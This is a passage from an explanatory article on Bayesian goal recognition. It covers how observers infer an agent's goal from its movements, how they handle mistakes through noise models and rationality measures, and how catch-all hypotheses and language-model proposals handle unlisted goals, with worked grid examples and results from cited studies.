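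Schachner and Carey's account also doesn't describe how to recover from an all-zero case. An observer who gives movement-based goals a small prior from the start has a hypothesis that can explain any trajectory, so the normalising sum is never zero. Bayes' rule then works as usual, and the result depends on priors that the experiments didn't measure. People know that others dance, exercise and perform rituals, but if a delivery robot went east, east, north, an unlisted address would be a much better guess than a dance.

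People's conclusions tell us more about an agent's intent when the agent is trying to communicate, because someone who wants to send a signal has a reason to choose movements that others will recognise as one. Most people would see a signal if someone walked two squares east and back in front of an observer, and this makes it more likely that she meant it as one.

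## How far does allowing for mistakes solve the problem?

A noise model gives actions that do not serve the goal a small positive probability, so an observer who uses one no longer gets zero divided by zero every time the agent takes a wrong step. But the observer has to decide how likely each kind of mistake is, and the inferred goal depends on that decision.

### Error rates and the Boltzmann rule

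The simplest noise model is a fixed error rate, as in the earlier calculation with δ. If the optimal actions share a probability of 0.9 equally and the other actions share the remaining 0.1, A has a posterior of 0.973 after east, east, north.

A fixed error rate treats all mistakes alike. A driver who picks a road that takes a minute longer is as improbable as one who sets off in the opposite direction. The Boltzmann rule, named after a formula in physics, makes costly mistakes rarer:

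$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a',g)}}$$

Here *Q(s, a, g)* is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then pursuing goal *g* as well as possible. On the grid, it is minus the number of moves this takes. The constant *β* sets how strongly the agent prefers better actions. If *β* is 0, all actions are equally probable whatever the goal, so behaviour carries no information about it. As *β* grows without limit, the probability of any non-optimal action approaches zero, and the observer becomes the strict observer.

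On the open grid, every wrong move makes the trip two moves longer. With *β* = 1, a wrong move is therefore about 7.4 times (*e*²) less probable than a right one. The posterior of A after east, east, north depends heavily on *β*:

| *β* | Likelihood under A | Posterior of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.995 |
| approaching infinity | approaches 0 | approaches 1 |

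When *β* goes from 1 to 2, the likelihood of the trajectory under A falls to a third of its earlier value, yet the observer becomes more confident in A. This happens because the likelihood under B falls by a larger factor, and the posterior depends only on the ratio between the two.

### Actions that have nothing to do with the goal

Some actions have nothing to do with the goal, like picking up a plate while making soup. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, call a sequence of observations noisy if it contains at least one action that was not part of the agent's plan. In their version of the recognition problem, the observer has to assume a maximum noise level in advance. An observer who accepts that one observation in three may be spurious can explain "east, east, north" by goal A if they ignore "north", because the two moves east begin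 a shortest path to A. Explaining the sequence by B would mean ignoring both moves east.

Ignoring an unexplained move works well if the observer's sensor was faulty. But if the agent really did move north, an observer who ignores the move will also be wrong about where the agent is.

Zhang and colleagues keep the extra action and let the agent insert it into its plan. In their model, an agent first chooses a way to break its task down into actions, then carries them out one at a time, picking at random among those it can do next, including any inserted actions. A goal with a positive prior has a positive posterior if and only if some plan that achieves the goal, with insertions allowed, contains the observed actions in order.

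They also prove that each additional inserted action lowers the goal's likelihood. For example, suppose a recipe has three actions in a fixed order and the observer sees all three. The cook never has a choice, so the order has probability 1. The model also assumes that the observer is equally likely to have looked at any of the plan's four stages, from before the first action to after the last. The probability of seeing the finished recipe is therefore 1/4, which makes the likelihood 1 × 1/4 = 1/4.

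Now suppose the cook does one unrelated action just before the last step, though it could have come at any time. The cook had two options at each of the first three steps, so this order has probability 1/8. The plan now has four actions, so the factor for seeing it finished is 1/5. The likelihood falls from 1/4 to 1/40, but it is not zero.

The model takes the set of inserted actions as given and does not assign it a probability. A bizarre extra action therefore lowers a goal's probability no more than an ordinary one that was available at the same times. A goal also still has a positive posterior only if some plan for it succeeds. If the cook drops the only egg, no insertion can make a boiled egg possible, and the likelihood remains zero.

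The guarantee for their practical algorithm depends on a planner that allows insertions and always finds a plan if there is one. They had no such planner, so their accuracy figures come entirely from trajectories without inserted actions. In the kitchen with over 1,000 possible goals, with every action observed, the new method and the older recognizer by Höller and colleagues named the right goal first in the following percentages of cases:

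| Share of the trajectory seen | New method | Older recognizer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.5% |

The new method did better than the older recognizer early on and worse later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later results to the test data, in which the cooks always followed the cheapest plan, as the older recognizer assumes. On a second set of problems, after a fifth of the trajectory, the new method's top three guesses included the true goal in 90% of cases. The older recognizer returns only one answer, which was correct in 65% of cases, so the comparison is between three guesses and one.

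### Plans that fail

People also make mistakes because planning is hard. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a recognizer that models this directly, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). The agent in their model searches through possible future states until it reaches a limit, moves to the last state it considered, and then searches again from there, so it can act without a complete plan. With their settings, it examines 38 states per search on average. The search is slightly random, but it favours states that seem to lie on a short route to the goal.

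One test domain for SIPS is a maze with locked doors, coloured gems and keys that work only once. In one trajectory, the agent picks up a key and uses it on the first door on the way to the blue gem. It should have collected two other keys first, and it can no longer reach the gem. A recognizer that compares the costs of successful plans would give the blue gem probability zero at this point. SIPS gives it the highest probability of any goal, because an agent that wants the blue gem and doesn't look far enough ahead would plausibly waste the key this way.

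SIPS doesn't make every mistake likely. Planning is easy on an open grid. With the settings used in the tests and an accurate estimate of distance, an agent heading for A that has already moved two squares east is hundreds of millions of times as likely to consider the next square east as the one to the north. A turn north would still be almost impossible to explain. A dropped egg is also hard to explain, because it results from clumsiness rather than a short-sighted plan.

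SIPS runs the model with a particle filter, in which each particle is a guess at the goal and the plan so far. If the observer assumed perfect sensors, any particle that predicted the wrong state would drop to weight zero. SIPS therefore assumes some sensor noise as well as imperfect planning. It can also propose new goals and plans to replace particles that no longer fit, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported results without this feature because ten particles per goal were enough.

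"Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents" compares SIPS with a recognizer based on the Boltzmann rule, which has to calculate the value of actions for every goal in advance. In two of the four domains, this calculation was too large to finish, and the recognizer did no better than guessing. The paper therefore also tests a version that was given the states the agent would visit. The table shows how both did three quarters of the way through each trajectory.

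| Domain | Number of goals | Right goal ranked first: SIPS | Boltzmann | Average probability of the right goal: SIPS | Boltzmann |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 86% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 96% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Cyberattacks | 20 | 87% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The Boltzmann recognizer ranked the right goal first more often than SIPS did, helped by information that no real observer would have. SIPS was usually more confident in the right goal, and it did better a quarter of the way through in every domain except cyberattacks.

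SIPS also matched human judgment more closely than the Boltzmann recognizer did. Eight people watched ten trajectories, six of which were inefficient or failed, and their ratings correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the Boltzmann recognizer. In one trajectory, the agent turned back to fetch a second key that it needed only for the blue gem. People and SIPS then switched to favouring the blue gem as the agent's goal. The Boltzmann recognizer still favoured the yellow gem, because under the Boltzmann rule an agent is fairly likely to undo its own moves by chance.

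The inefficient trajectories in the accuracy tests came from the same model of planning that SIPS assumes, which gave it a considerable advantage. On trajectories by five people, SIPS ranked the right goal first in 79% of the maze problems and 73% of the block problems. Its worst result was 43%, for simulated agents that used a much cruder estimate of how far they were from spelling their word. In all these tests, the list of possible goals that SIPS considered included the right one.

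Because *GRAIL* learns from demonstrations, nobody has to specify the mistakes by hand, which matters when deviations are habits. In the paper's example, someone can reach the grocery shop equally quickly by going east or north first, but always goes north to walk through a park. If they set off east, they are probably going to work. A recognizer that considers only efficiency would miss this, and treating the habit as random error would not help.

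In a *GRAIL* test with six goals, the agents made unnecessary turns before every action. After 30% of the trajectory, the best version of *GRAIL* had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for a recognizer that had learned optimal behaviour. But *GRAIL* had trained on trajectories with the same unnecessary turns, so the test doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar mistakes.

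People may rely on familiarity in a similar way. In *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition*, Treger and Kaminka (2021) propose that people infer a goal by matching what they see to plans they already know. Their preliminary algorithm explained one set of human judgments significantly better than existing algorithms did.

### More confident with every loop

Suppose that after moving east, east, north, the agent walks in a small loop (west, south, east, north) back to where it was. For an observer with the fixed error rate of 0.1, A's posterior rises from 0.973 to 0.980, even though the loop should presumably make the observer less sure of what the agent wants. The posterior is 0.985 after a second loop and 0.998 after ten.

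The loop contains two mistakes whichever goal the agent has. The moves west and north are mistakes if the goal is A, and the moves south and east are mistakes if it is B. But the bottom row of the loop lies on the only shortest path to A, so an agent heading for A has one good move there instead of two. Its move east therefore has probability 0.9 instead of 0.45. Its wrong move north is less probable than it would be with two good moves, because the remaining 0.1 is split among three wrong moves instead of two. Overall, each loop is 4/3 times as probable under A as under B.

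This happens only because of where the loop is. A loop that avoids A's row and B's column would leave the posterior at 0.973 however often the agent repeated it, and a loop along B's column would favour B. No loop can make the observer less confident in both goals, because their posteriors must add up to one. The aimlessness does show up in the normalising sum, which falls from 0.014 after three moves to about six in a billion after two loops. By then, the trajectory would be 38 times as probable under random movement, but an observer whose hypotheses don't include random movement can't use this.

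*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proves that Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula has a related fault. If an agent wastes effort in a way that adds the same cost to every goal, the formula always raises the probability of whichever goal was already most likely.

The cause is the 1 in the denominator of the formula, 1/(1 + *e*^*β*Δ). It lowers the score most for the goal with the smallest cost difference. For east, east, north, with *β* = 1, it lowers A's score by 12% and B's by 2%, compared with the simpler formula 1/*e*^*β*Δ. Adding a loop raises both cost differences by four, so the 1 has almost no effect and A loses most of its disadvantage. A's posterior rises from 0.869 to 0.881, and can never rise above that. This fault is therefore much milder than the one in the fixed-rate model, but it occurs wherever the loop is placed.

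Masters and Sardina also show that the formula's most probable goal can change abruptly. In their example, an agent zigzags across a grid with three goals. The formula gives the third goal a probability of 0.98 at one point and the first goal 0.995 a few steps later, so an observer who saw only one of these results would have no reason to doubt it.

### Reducing confidence when every goal fits badly

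Masters and Sardina's remedy is to measure how inefficient the agent has been and to lower *β* accordingly. Their rationality measure is

$$RM = \max_{g}\; \frac{c(g)}{c(g, o)}$$

where *c(g)* is the cost of the cheapest plan for the goal, and *c(g, o)* is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observations. An agent that is on an optimal route to any of the listed goals scores 1. The score falls only if the agent has wasted effort with respect to all of them. They then set

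$$P(g \mid o) \propto e^{-\beta \Delta(g)}, \quad \beta = RM^{\gamma}$$

where Δ(*g*) is the same cost difference as in the 2010 formula and the constant *γ* sets how quickly confidence falls. The exponential has no added 1, which removes the fault described above.

With *γ* = 2, the probabilities of the two confident answers for the zigzagging agent become 0.63 and 0.60, and by the end of the path the three goals have probabilities of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.36. In another example, an agent starts on an optimal path towards the first goal and then keeps circling back to the same square. The probability of that goal falls from 0.98 on the first visit to the square to 0.58 on the second and 0.34 on the tenth, which is close to the 1/3 expected by chance.

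Masters and Sardina prove that their formula always ranks the goals in the same order as the 2010 formula. Their formula therefore can't rank the right goal first more often, but it can assign a lower probability to a wrong goal that it ranks first. Their examples are paths drawn to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how well the new probabilities match how often each goal is correct.

Early detours also continue to affect the measure after the agent stops making them. If the agent on our grid makes two loops and then walks straight to A, the formula gives A a probability of only 0.66 when the agent is standing on it. Masters and Sardina leave the problem of restoring confidence for future work.

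A low score doesn't necessarily mean the agent is irrational, because the measure considers only listed goals. An agent that walks straight from the start to goal C, two squares east and four north, scores 0.5 if the list contains only A and B. The formula then gives B a probability of 0.73. The agent made no mistakes, but the observer would wrongly infer that it was a poor planner heading for B.

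*Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 work by Masters and Sardina as concluding that goal recognition can flag non-rational behaviour but can't solve the problem it poses. A flag can still be useful. The 2026 study asked 30 people to watch videos of agents that might be pursuing harmful goals and press a button when the behaviour became suspicious. Agents that loitered near a harmful goal remained suspicious for longer than those that took deceptive detours or headed for two goals at once. This suggests that people treat aimlessness as informative, whereas a recognizer that reports only posteriors doesn't show it. However, the participants knew that some goals were dangerous, so the study doesn't show that aimless behaviour looks suspicious in general.

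### Inferring *β* along with the goal

An observer can treat *β* as another unknown and apply Bayes' rule to it, instead of calculating it from a formula. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues did this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) for a small drone flying in a room where someone is walking. They call *β* model confidence, where other researchers usually call it the person's rationality, because a person who looks irrational may be avoiding an obstacle that the robot doesn't know about.

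The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of *β*, or for each pairing of a value with a goal if there are several possible goals. After every step, it multiplies each probability by the Boltzmann probability of that step and normalises. If the person keeps doing things that no listed goal predicts, low values of *β* gain probability, and the robot's predictions spread out over more of the room. Between steps, the robot moves the probabilities of the different values slightly closer together. This gradually reduces the influence of old observations, so the robot can regain confidence, which Masters and Sardina's formula does not allow.

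The same idea works only partly on the grid. The last column of the table shows the result for an observer who considers four values of *β* (0, 0.5, 1 and 2), treats them as equally probable beforehand whatever the goal, and doesn't discount old observations.

| Trajectory | Fixed error rate of 0.1 | 2010 formula, *β* = 1 | Masters and Sardina, *γ* = 2 | Inferring *β* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
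| East, east, north | 0.973 | 0.869 | 0.709 | 0.817 |
| Then one loop | 0.980 | 0.881 | 0.579 | 0.788 |
| Then two loops | 0.985 | 0.881 | 0.541 | 0.785 |
| Then ten loops | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.504 | 0.832 |

(All figures are probabilities of A.)

The observer learns that the agent is erratic, as the probability that *β* is 0.5 or less rises from 0.54 after three moves to 0.88 after two loops. At first this makes A less probable. But an agent with *β* = 0.5 that wants A is about 5% more likely to walk each loop than one that moves at random, for the same accidental reason as before. Over many loops this difference adds up, and A becomes more probable again. Inferring *β* prevents the observer from being very confident early on, but confidence can still rise again as the behaviour grows more aimless.

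This may not matter much for a robot that needs to avoid people, because it needs to know where someone might be in the next few seconds, not what they want. Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated drone. They compared inferring *β* with fixing it at 0.05 (very low confidence) or 10 (very high confidence).

When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods were similarly safe. When they walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the drone that inferred *β* almost always kept a safe distance and reached its own destination sooner, while the other two came closer to people. In a third test, people visited two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which was not on the drone's list of goals. All three drones kept similar distances from people, but the one that inferred *β* was several seconds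 faster.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) has since made this kind of prediction much faster. The system infers *β* and the goal together, and can update its predictions for one person about 125 times per second. When Lu and colleagues tested it with a wheeled robot in a room with up to five people, the predictions covered so much of the free space that the robot became too cautious, and they had to rule out sudden fast movements by people who were standing still. The robot also had some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour. They measured computing speed, and don't report how often the system identified the right goal.

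A low *β* indicates that the model fits badly, but not why. The coffee spill and the unlisted destination both led Fisac and colleagues' drone to infer a low *β*, although people were walking sensibly in both cases. The drone therefore predicted that they would wander. Someone returning to the starting point was about as predictable as someone walking to a known goal, but no value of *β* would have let the drone predict where that person was going.

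## How can an observer leave room for a goal it has not listed?

An observer can add the hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is right, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. With a catch-all, Bayes' rule can lower the probability of every listed goal at once.

An observer that adds a "none of the above" hypothesis to its list of goals has to choose a prior, the probability that the list is wrong or incomplete, and a likelihood, the probability of the trajectory if the list is wrong. The likelihood is much harder to choose, because "none of the above" doesn't describe what the agent would do.

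### A robot takes a detour

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, model a person watching a robot. The person considers several models of the robot, each with its own goal, and a catch-all model, M⁰, for anything she hasn't thought of. M⁰ gives every possible behaviour the same small likelihood, as if the robot acted at random, which is the Boltzmann rule with *β* = 0. M⁰ also has a smaller prior than the other models.

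In one example, an office robot can move only down, left or right, and it can't enter the same square twice. The floor manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail, though she knows there may be tasks she hasn't considered. The robot is delivering coffee and is supposed to make this clear by how it moves.

Earlier research had the robot choose the path that gives its true goal the highest posterior, and assumed that the observer never considers goals outside her list. In this framework, that means giving M⁰ a prior of zero. The robot then does best by making a long detour that puts the mail out of reach. Although the detour is a very inefficient way to fetch coffee, it rules out fetching the mail, so by Bayes' rule the manager becomes certain that the goal is coffee.

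Suppose M⁰ has a prior of 0.01 and the two goals, coffee and mail, share the rest equally. The detour has a likelihood of one in a million if the goal is coffee, zero if it is mail, and one in a thousand under M⁰. The posterior of M⁰ is then 0.95, so the manager concludes that she was wrong about the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues draw the general lesson that a robot can't make its goal clear through behaviour that the observer can't explain.

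Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) tested this online with an earlier version of the framework, in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. One group saw a robot take a detour that ruled out the mail, and another saw it take a direct path to the coffee. Of the 30 people who saw the detour and understood the rules, 27 said the robot wanted neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 who saw the direct path, 28 correctly said coffee.

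However, the study gave people reason to doubt the list. The instructions said the robot might have other tasks, and the picture included a plant and a bin. Someone who answered "neither" might have thought the robot was heading for the bin or that it had broken down, and M⁰ doesn't distinguish between these explanations either.

### A catch-all on the grid

Suppose the observer on the grid gives A and B priors of 0.45 each and the catch-all a prior of 0.10. As before, an agent heading for A or B errs on 10% of its moves, so the sequence east, east, north has a likelihood of 0.027 under A and 0.00075 under B. Under the catch-all, each of the four possible moves has probability 1/4 at every step, so the likelihood is (1/4)³, or about 0.0156.

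The posterior probabilities are 0.86 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.11 for the catch-all. A single wrong turn hardly changes the probability that the list is wrong, because the three moves are still more likely under A than by chance.

If the agent then walks the small loop from the previous section (west, south, east, north), the catch-all's posterior rises to 0.42, and to 0.81 after a second loop. Each loop is almost six times as probable under the catch-all as under A, so it counts against A, whereas the same loops made the observer more confident in A when there was no catch-all.

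A different prior for the catch-all mostly changes how long this takes:

| Prior of the catch-all | After east, east, north | After one loop | After two loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

(All figures are posteriors of the catch-all. A and B share the rest of the prior equally.)

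With a prior of 0.01, the catch-all becomes more likely than not after the third loop, and with 0.001 after the fourth. So an observer can recover from a prior that is far too low, as long as it is above zero.

A badly chosen likelihood can do more damage. Suppose the agent could also do things that never bring it closer to a goal, such as waiting, beeping or waving. It does none of them and makes exactly the same moves as before. The catch-all now spreads its probability evenly over a longer list of actions, and the noise model spreads the 10% for errors over more wrong actions. With a prior of 0.10, the catch-all's posterior becomes:

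| Available actions | After east, east, north | After one loop | After two loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

If the observer lists 20 possible actions for the robot, walking in circles is evidence for A. The catch-all gives every move in the loop a probability of 1/20, whereas under A only the two mistakes are that improbable or more so. With 15 or more actions, each additional loop favours A over the catch-all, so more data makes the error worse. An observer can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour by describing the robot's abilities in more detail.

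Extra options that would have served the goal well can also make behaviour more surprising. In another part of the 2020 study, 22 people compared similar detours on two maps and rated their surprise from 0 to 10. The average rating was 8.2 on the map with more good routes to the goal and 7.6 on the other.

### An unlisted goal looks like no goal

Goal C is two squares east and four north of the start. Under the random catch-all, six moves straight to C have the same likelihood as any other sequence of six moves (1/4,096), so an observer using it cannot distinguish an agent with an unlisted goal from an agent with no goal. The earlier comparison between an unlisted goal and no goal worked only because each explanation had its own likelihood.

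If the agent walks straight to C, an unlisted goal, the observer with four actions and a prior of 0.10 assigns posteriors of 0.54 to B, 0.43 to the catch-all and 0.03 to A. This walk raises the catch-all's probability much less than two aimless loops did, because most of the moves to C also bring the agent closer to B.

The catch-all also doesn't help predict such an agent's next move. After moving east, east and north, an agent that wants C will very probably go north again, but the catch-all still gives each direction a probability of 1/4.

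The observer could split the catch-all into "moves at random" and "has an unlisted goal". The second part then needs a likelihood, so the observer has to specify which goals might be missing and how probable each one is. On a grid, it can average over all the unlisted squares, but it is much less clear what to average over when someone is moving around a kitchen.

### The likelihood of "none of the above"

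Philosophers of science have faced the same problem with scientific theories. Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists should keep a catch-all hypothesis for theories nobody has proposed yet, but should not give it a numerical prior. Wesley Salmon objected in 1990 that its likelihood is just as hard to determine, because scientists would have to predict the future course of science to say how probable the evidence would be if every current theory were false.

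In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) treat a hypothesis as one or more rules that assign a probability to every possible observation. "The agent wants A and errs on 10% of its moves" is such a rule. The catch-all contains every rule that no listed hypothesis uses. Some of these rules make the trajectory certain and others make it impossible, and an observer can't average the probabilities they give it without a weight for each rule.

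They propose an "open-minded Bayesianism" that leaves the numbers unspecified. Write *τ* for the prior of the catch-all and *x(o)* for its likelihood. If A and B share the rest of the prior equally, then

$$P(A \mid o) = \frac{\frac{1-\tau}{2}\,P(o \mid A)}{\frac{1-\tau}{2}\,\big(P(o \mid A) + P(o \mid B)\big) + \tau\,x(o)}$$

Calculating this requires values for *τ* and *x(o)*. But the formula for B has the same denominator, so the odds between A and B don't depend on either value. After east, east, north, the odds are 36 to 1 in favour of A.

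The probability that the list is wrong is still undetermined. Even with *τ* fixed at 0.1, the catch-all's posterior can be anything from 0, if *x(o)* = 0, to 0.89, if *x(o)* = 1. The random agent's 1/64 is one possible value of *x(o)*.

Wenmackers and Romeijn call this the vocal version, because the unknowns appear in every calculation. In their silent version, the observer leaves out the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the list. "A has probability 0.973" then means "if the goal is A or B, and the planning model is right, it is A with probability 0.973". This is more honest than presenting 0.973 as the unconditional probability of A. But it doesn't help a robot decide whether to act on A, because that decision also depends on how likely the list is to be right.

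### Adding a hypothesis later

The catch-all also gives the observer a place to put hypotheses that it thinks of later. In 1992, John Earman described how a new theory's prior could be taken from the catch-all, leaving the probabilities of older theories unchanged. But each new theory leaves less probability for the next, and Earman thought this approach described scientific revolutions poorly, because they introduce radically new theories.

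Wenmackers and Romeijn build their update rule on the idea anyway, and illustrate it with a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes precautions and 20% in one that doesn't. All five tests are positive. This has a probability of one in 10 billion in the careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 in the careless one, so it is more than three million times as likely in the careless kitchen. But five positives would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, and the inspector starts to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated.

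The inspector had not listed contaminated test strips as a hypothesis, so as an ordinary Bayesian she could not now give it a positive probability. As an open-minded Bayesian, she takes some prior from the catch-all and applies Bayes' rule to the old results. Contaminated strips would make five positive tests certain. If she gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.001 and splits the rest between the two kinds of kitchen, its posterior is 0.86. The odds between the two kinds of kitchen stay the same.

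Wenmackers and Romeijn say that the search for a new hypothesis typically starts when the evidence has a very low likelihood under every listed hypothesis, even though more probable evidence was possible. They don't offer this as a formal rule. Without the second condition, every long trajectory would prompt a search.

### How often something new turns up

The observer can sometimes estimate the prior probability of the catch-all hypothesis from experience. Sreedharan and colleagues cite Sandy Zabell's *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992) for the strategy of reserving a hypothesis for the unexpected. Zabell's paper is about how to predict the next observation when nobody knows in advance what kinds of thing exist, as when a biologist samples animals in an unexplored forest.

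In the simplest rule of this type, after *n* observations the next one is of a new kind with probability

$$P(\text{new}) = \frac{\theta}{n + \theta}$$

and of a kind seen *nᵢ* times before with probability *nᵢ*/(*n* + *θ*). The positive constant *θ* sets how readily the observer expects novelty. If the office robot has made 99 deliveries, all of coffee or mail, and *θ* is 1, the probability that its next task is something new is 1%.

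The rule assumes that the order of past observations doesn't matter, so it would mislead the manager if the robot had just received a software update. It also doesn't describe what the robot would do with a new task, so the catch-all still has no likelihood.

### Generating candidates from what the agent has done

A more useful response to a poor fit is to think of a goal that fits better. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) used a game called Block Words to study how people do this. One person stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word of three to eight letters, and an observer guesses the word. There are between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the starting blocks.

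Their program extends SIPS, the particle filter from 2020. After every move, it proposes ways to complete the partial words on the table, using statistics about which letters tend to follow which. If someone stacks *i* on top of *nk*, the program may propose "pink". It then works out how an agent with that goal would have acted from the beginning. If the next move puts *t* on top of the *p* block, "pink" becomes much less probable, because the agent would have to take the *t* off.

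Each new proposal gets the weight

$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,P(o \mid g)}{Q(g)}$$

where *Q(g)* is the probability that the program would propose goal *g* at this point. Without the division, words that come to mind easily would get too much weight just because the program proposes them often. The new proposals then join the particle filter's existing guesses. If the filter drops a goal, the program can propose it again later.

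In the experiment, 100 people each watched eight of 16 scenarios and could add or remove guesses as the stacking went on. In some scenarios, completing the latest partial word was a good strategy. In others, it suggested words that would have made the earlier moves irrational. Some scenarios had misleading first few moves, and a few had rare target words such as "chump".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much the models' probabilities overlapped with people's guesses, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

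| Compared with people's guesses | Overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Proposals filtered by inverse planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact Bayesian inference over all possible words | 0.31 |
| Proposals without inverse planning | 0.30–0.32 |
| Another group of people | 0.44 |

The combined model did best, but its lead was small, and the researchers had tuned its settings to match these same people. The most human-like version kept only two proposals at a time. Like people, it stuck to misleading early guesses, whereas versions with more proposals tended to recover.

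The differences between scenarios are better evidence that people check their ideas against the agent's behaviour. When some obvious completions were irrational, people and the combined model were considerably more accurate than the program that only completed words. The student thesis *Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains* (2025) also reports that people's goal predictions in a cooking task correlated with those of Bayesian models.

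The set of goals in Block Words is large but closed. The program takes its words from a dictionary, and the players knew that the goal was an English word. If someone spelled a surname outside the dictionary, none of the program's proposals would be right, however many it made.

### Asking a language model

A language model can suggest goals that nobody listed in advance. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a language model lists hypotheses about what an agent wants and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. In the best version, ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

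In one test, an agent walks towards a Japanese restaurant, sees whether it is open, and then goes back to eat at a Chinese one. The language model had written 20 hypotheses, including one that the agent chooses at random. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the method gave a 48% probability to the preference that best explained this behaviour (Japanese first, then Chinese, then Mexican). The same language model gave it 1% when asked for the posterior directly. When the restaurant was open and the agent still left, the method lowered this probability to 0.3% and gave 42% to three hypotheses of weak or no preference, including random choice.

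The method generates its hypotheses before the agent acts and doesn't revise them, so it can't add a preference that was missing at the start. Gelpí and colleagues suggest revising the list as the agent acts in future work. They also warn that language models may propose stereotyped explanations, and that applying Bayes' rule could then make these look well founded. *AutoToM* (2025) also uses a language model to propose hypotheses and estimate the probabilities. It discards unlikely hypotheses before applying Bayes' rule, so a bad early estimate could remove the correct hypothesis.

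In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe BALI, a cooking robot that uses a language model to add and remove possible dishes after each step, based on what the person has done and said. If BALI is too unsure, it asks a question, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled. They tested BALI in 967 simulated trials in which the person was making one of 30 recipes. The table compares BALI with and without the list of recipes, using a small language model.

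| | Right dish ranked first | Right dish in top three | Unnecessary steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No list, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| No list, with questions | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| List of 30, no questions | 62.5% | 88.9% | 1.9 |
| List of 30, with questions | 64.0% | 90.3% | 1.6 |

(The percentages are shares of time steps, and the last column is the average per trial.)

Without the list, BALI named the right dish at least about as often as with it, but took over twice as many unnecessary steps. Asking questions helped BALI much more when it had no list. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, so BALI could safely treat any action that didn't fit as a reason to change the list. Real cooks would be a harder test because they sometimes make mistakes, such as picking up the wrong jar.

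*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm whose program can reject every proposed goal. The user steers the arm with a joystick while a language model proposes goals, such as opening the oven. For each goal, the program works out how the arm should move and compares this with the user's input. If the user steers more than 90 degrees away from all of these movements, the program selects no goal and leaves the user in full control. The language model then takes the failure into account in its next proposals.

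This test avoids inventing a likelihood for unlisted goals, but it is lenient. If the user wants a cup that stands near the oven, the movements towards both may be so similar that the program never detects that the cup is missing from its list. The program limits the harm by helping only when a goal's probability exceeds 0.8, and even then its commands make up just 10% of the movement.

To decide when it has enough proposals, the program uses the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed:

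$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of goals proposed exactly once}}{\text{number of proposals}}$$

The program stops asking the language model for proposals when coverage reaches 95%, for instance when only one of 20 proposals is unlike all the others, and it drops goals that came up only once. But coverage measures how much of the language model's own repertoire the program has seen. If the model keeps repeating the same five goals, coverage is 100%, even if the user wants a sixth.

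In a study with 12 people, 11 preferred this system to direct control and to two other assistance methods. Its success rates and completion times were similar to those of direct control, but people spent less time steering. Fu and colleagues didn't report how often the program correctly detected that no proposed goal fitted.

### Goals invented to fit

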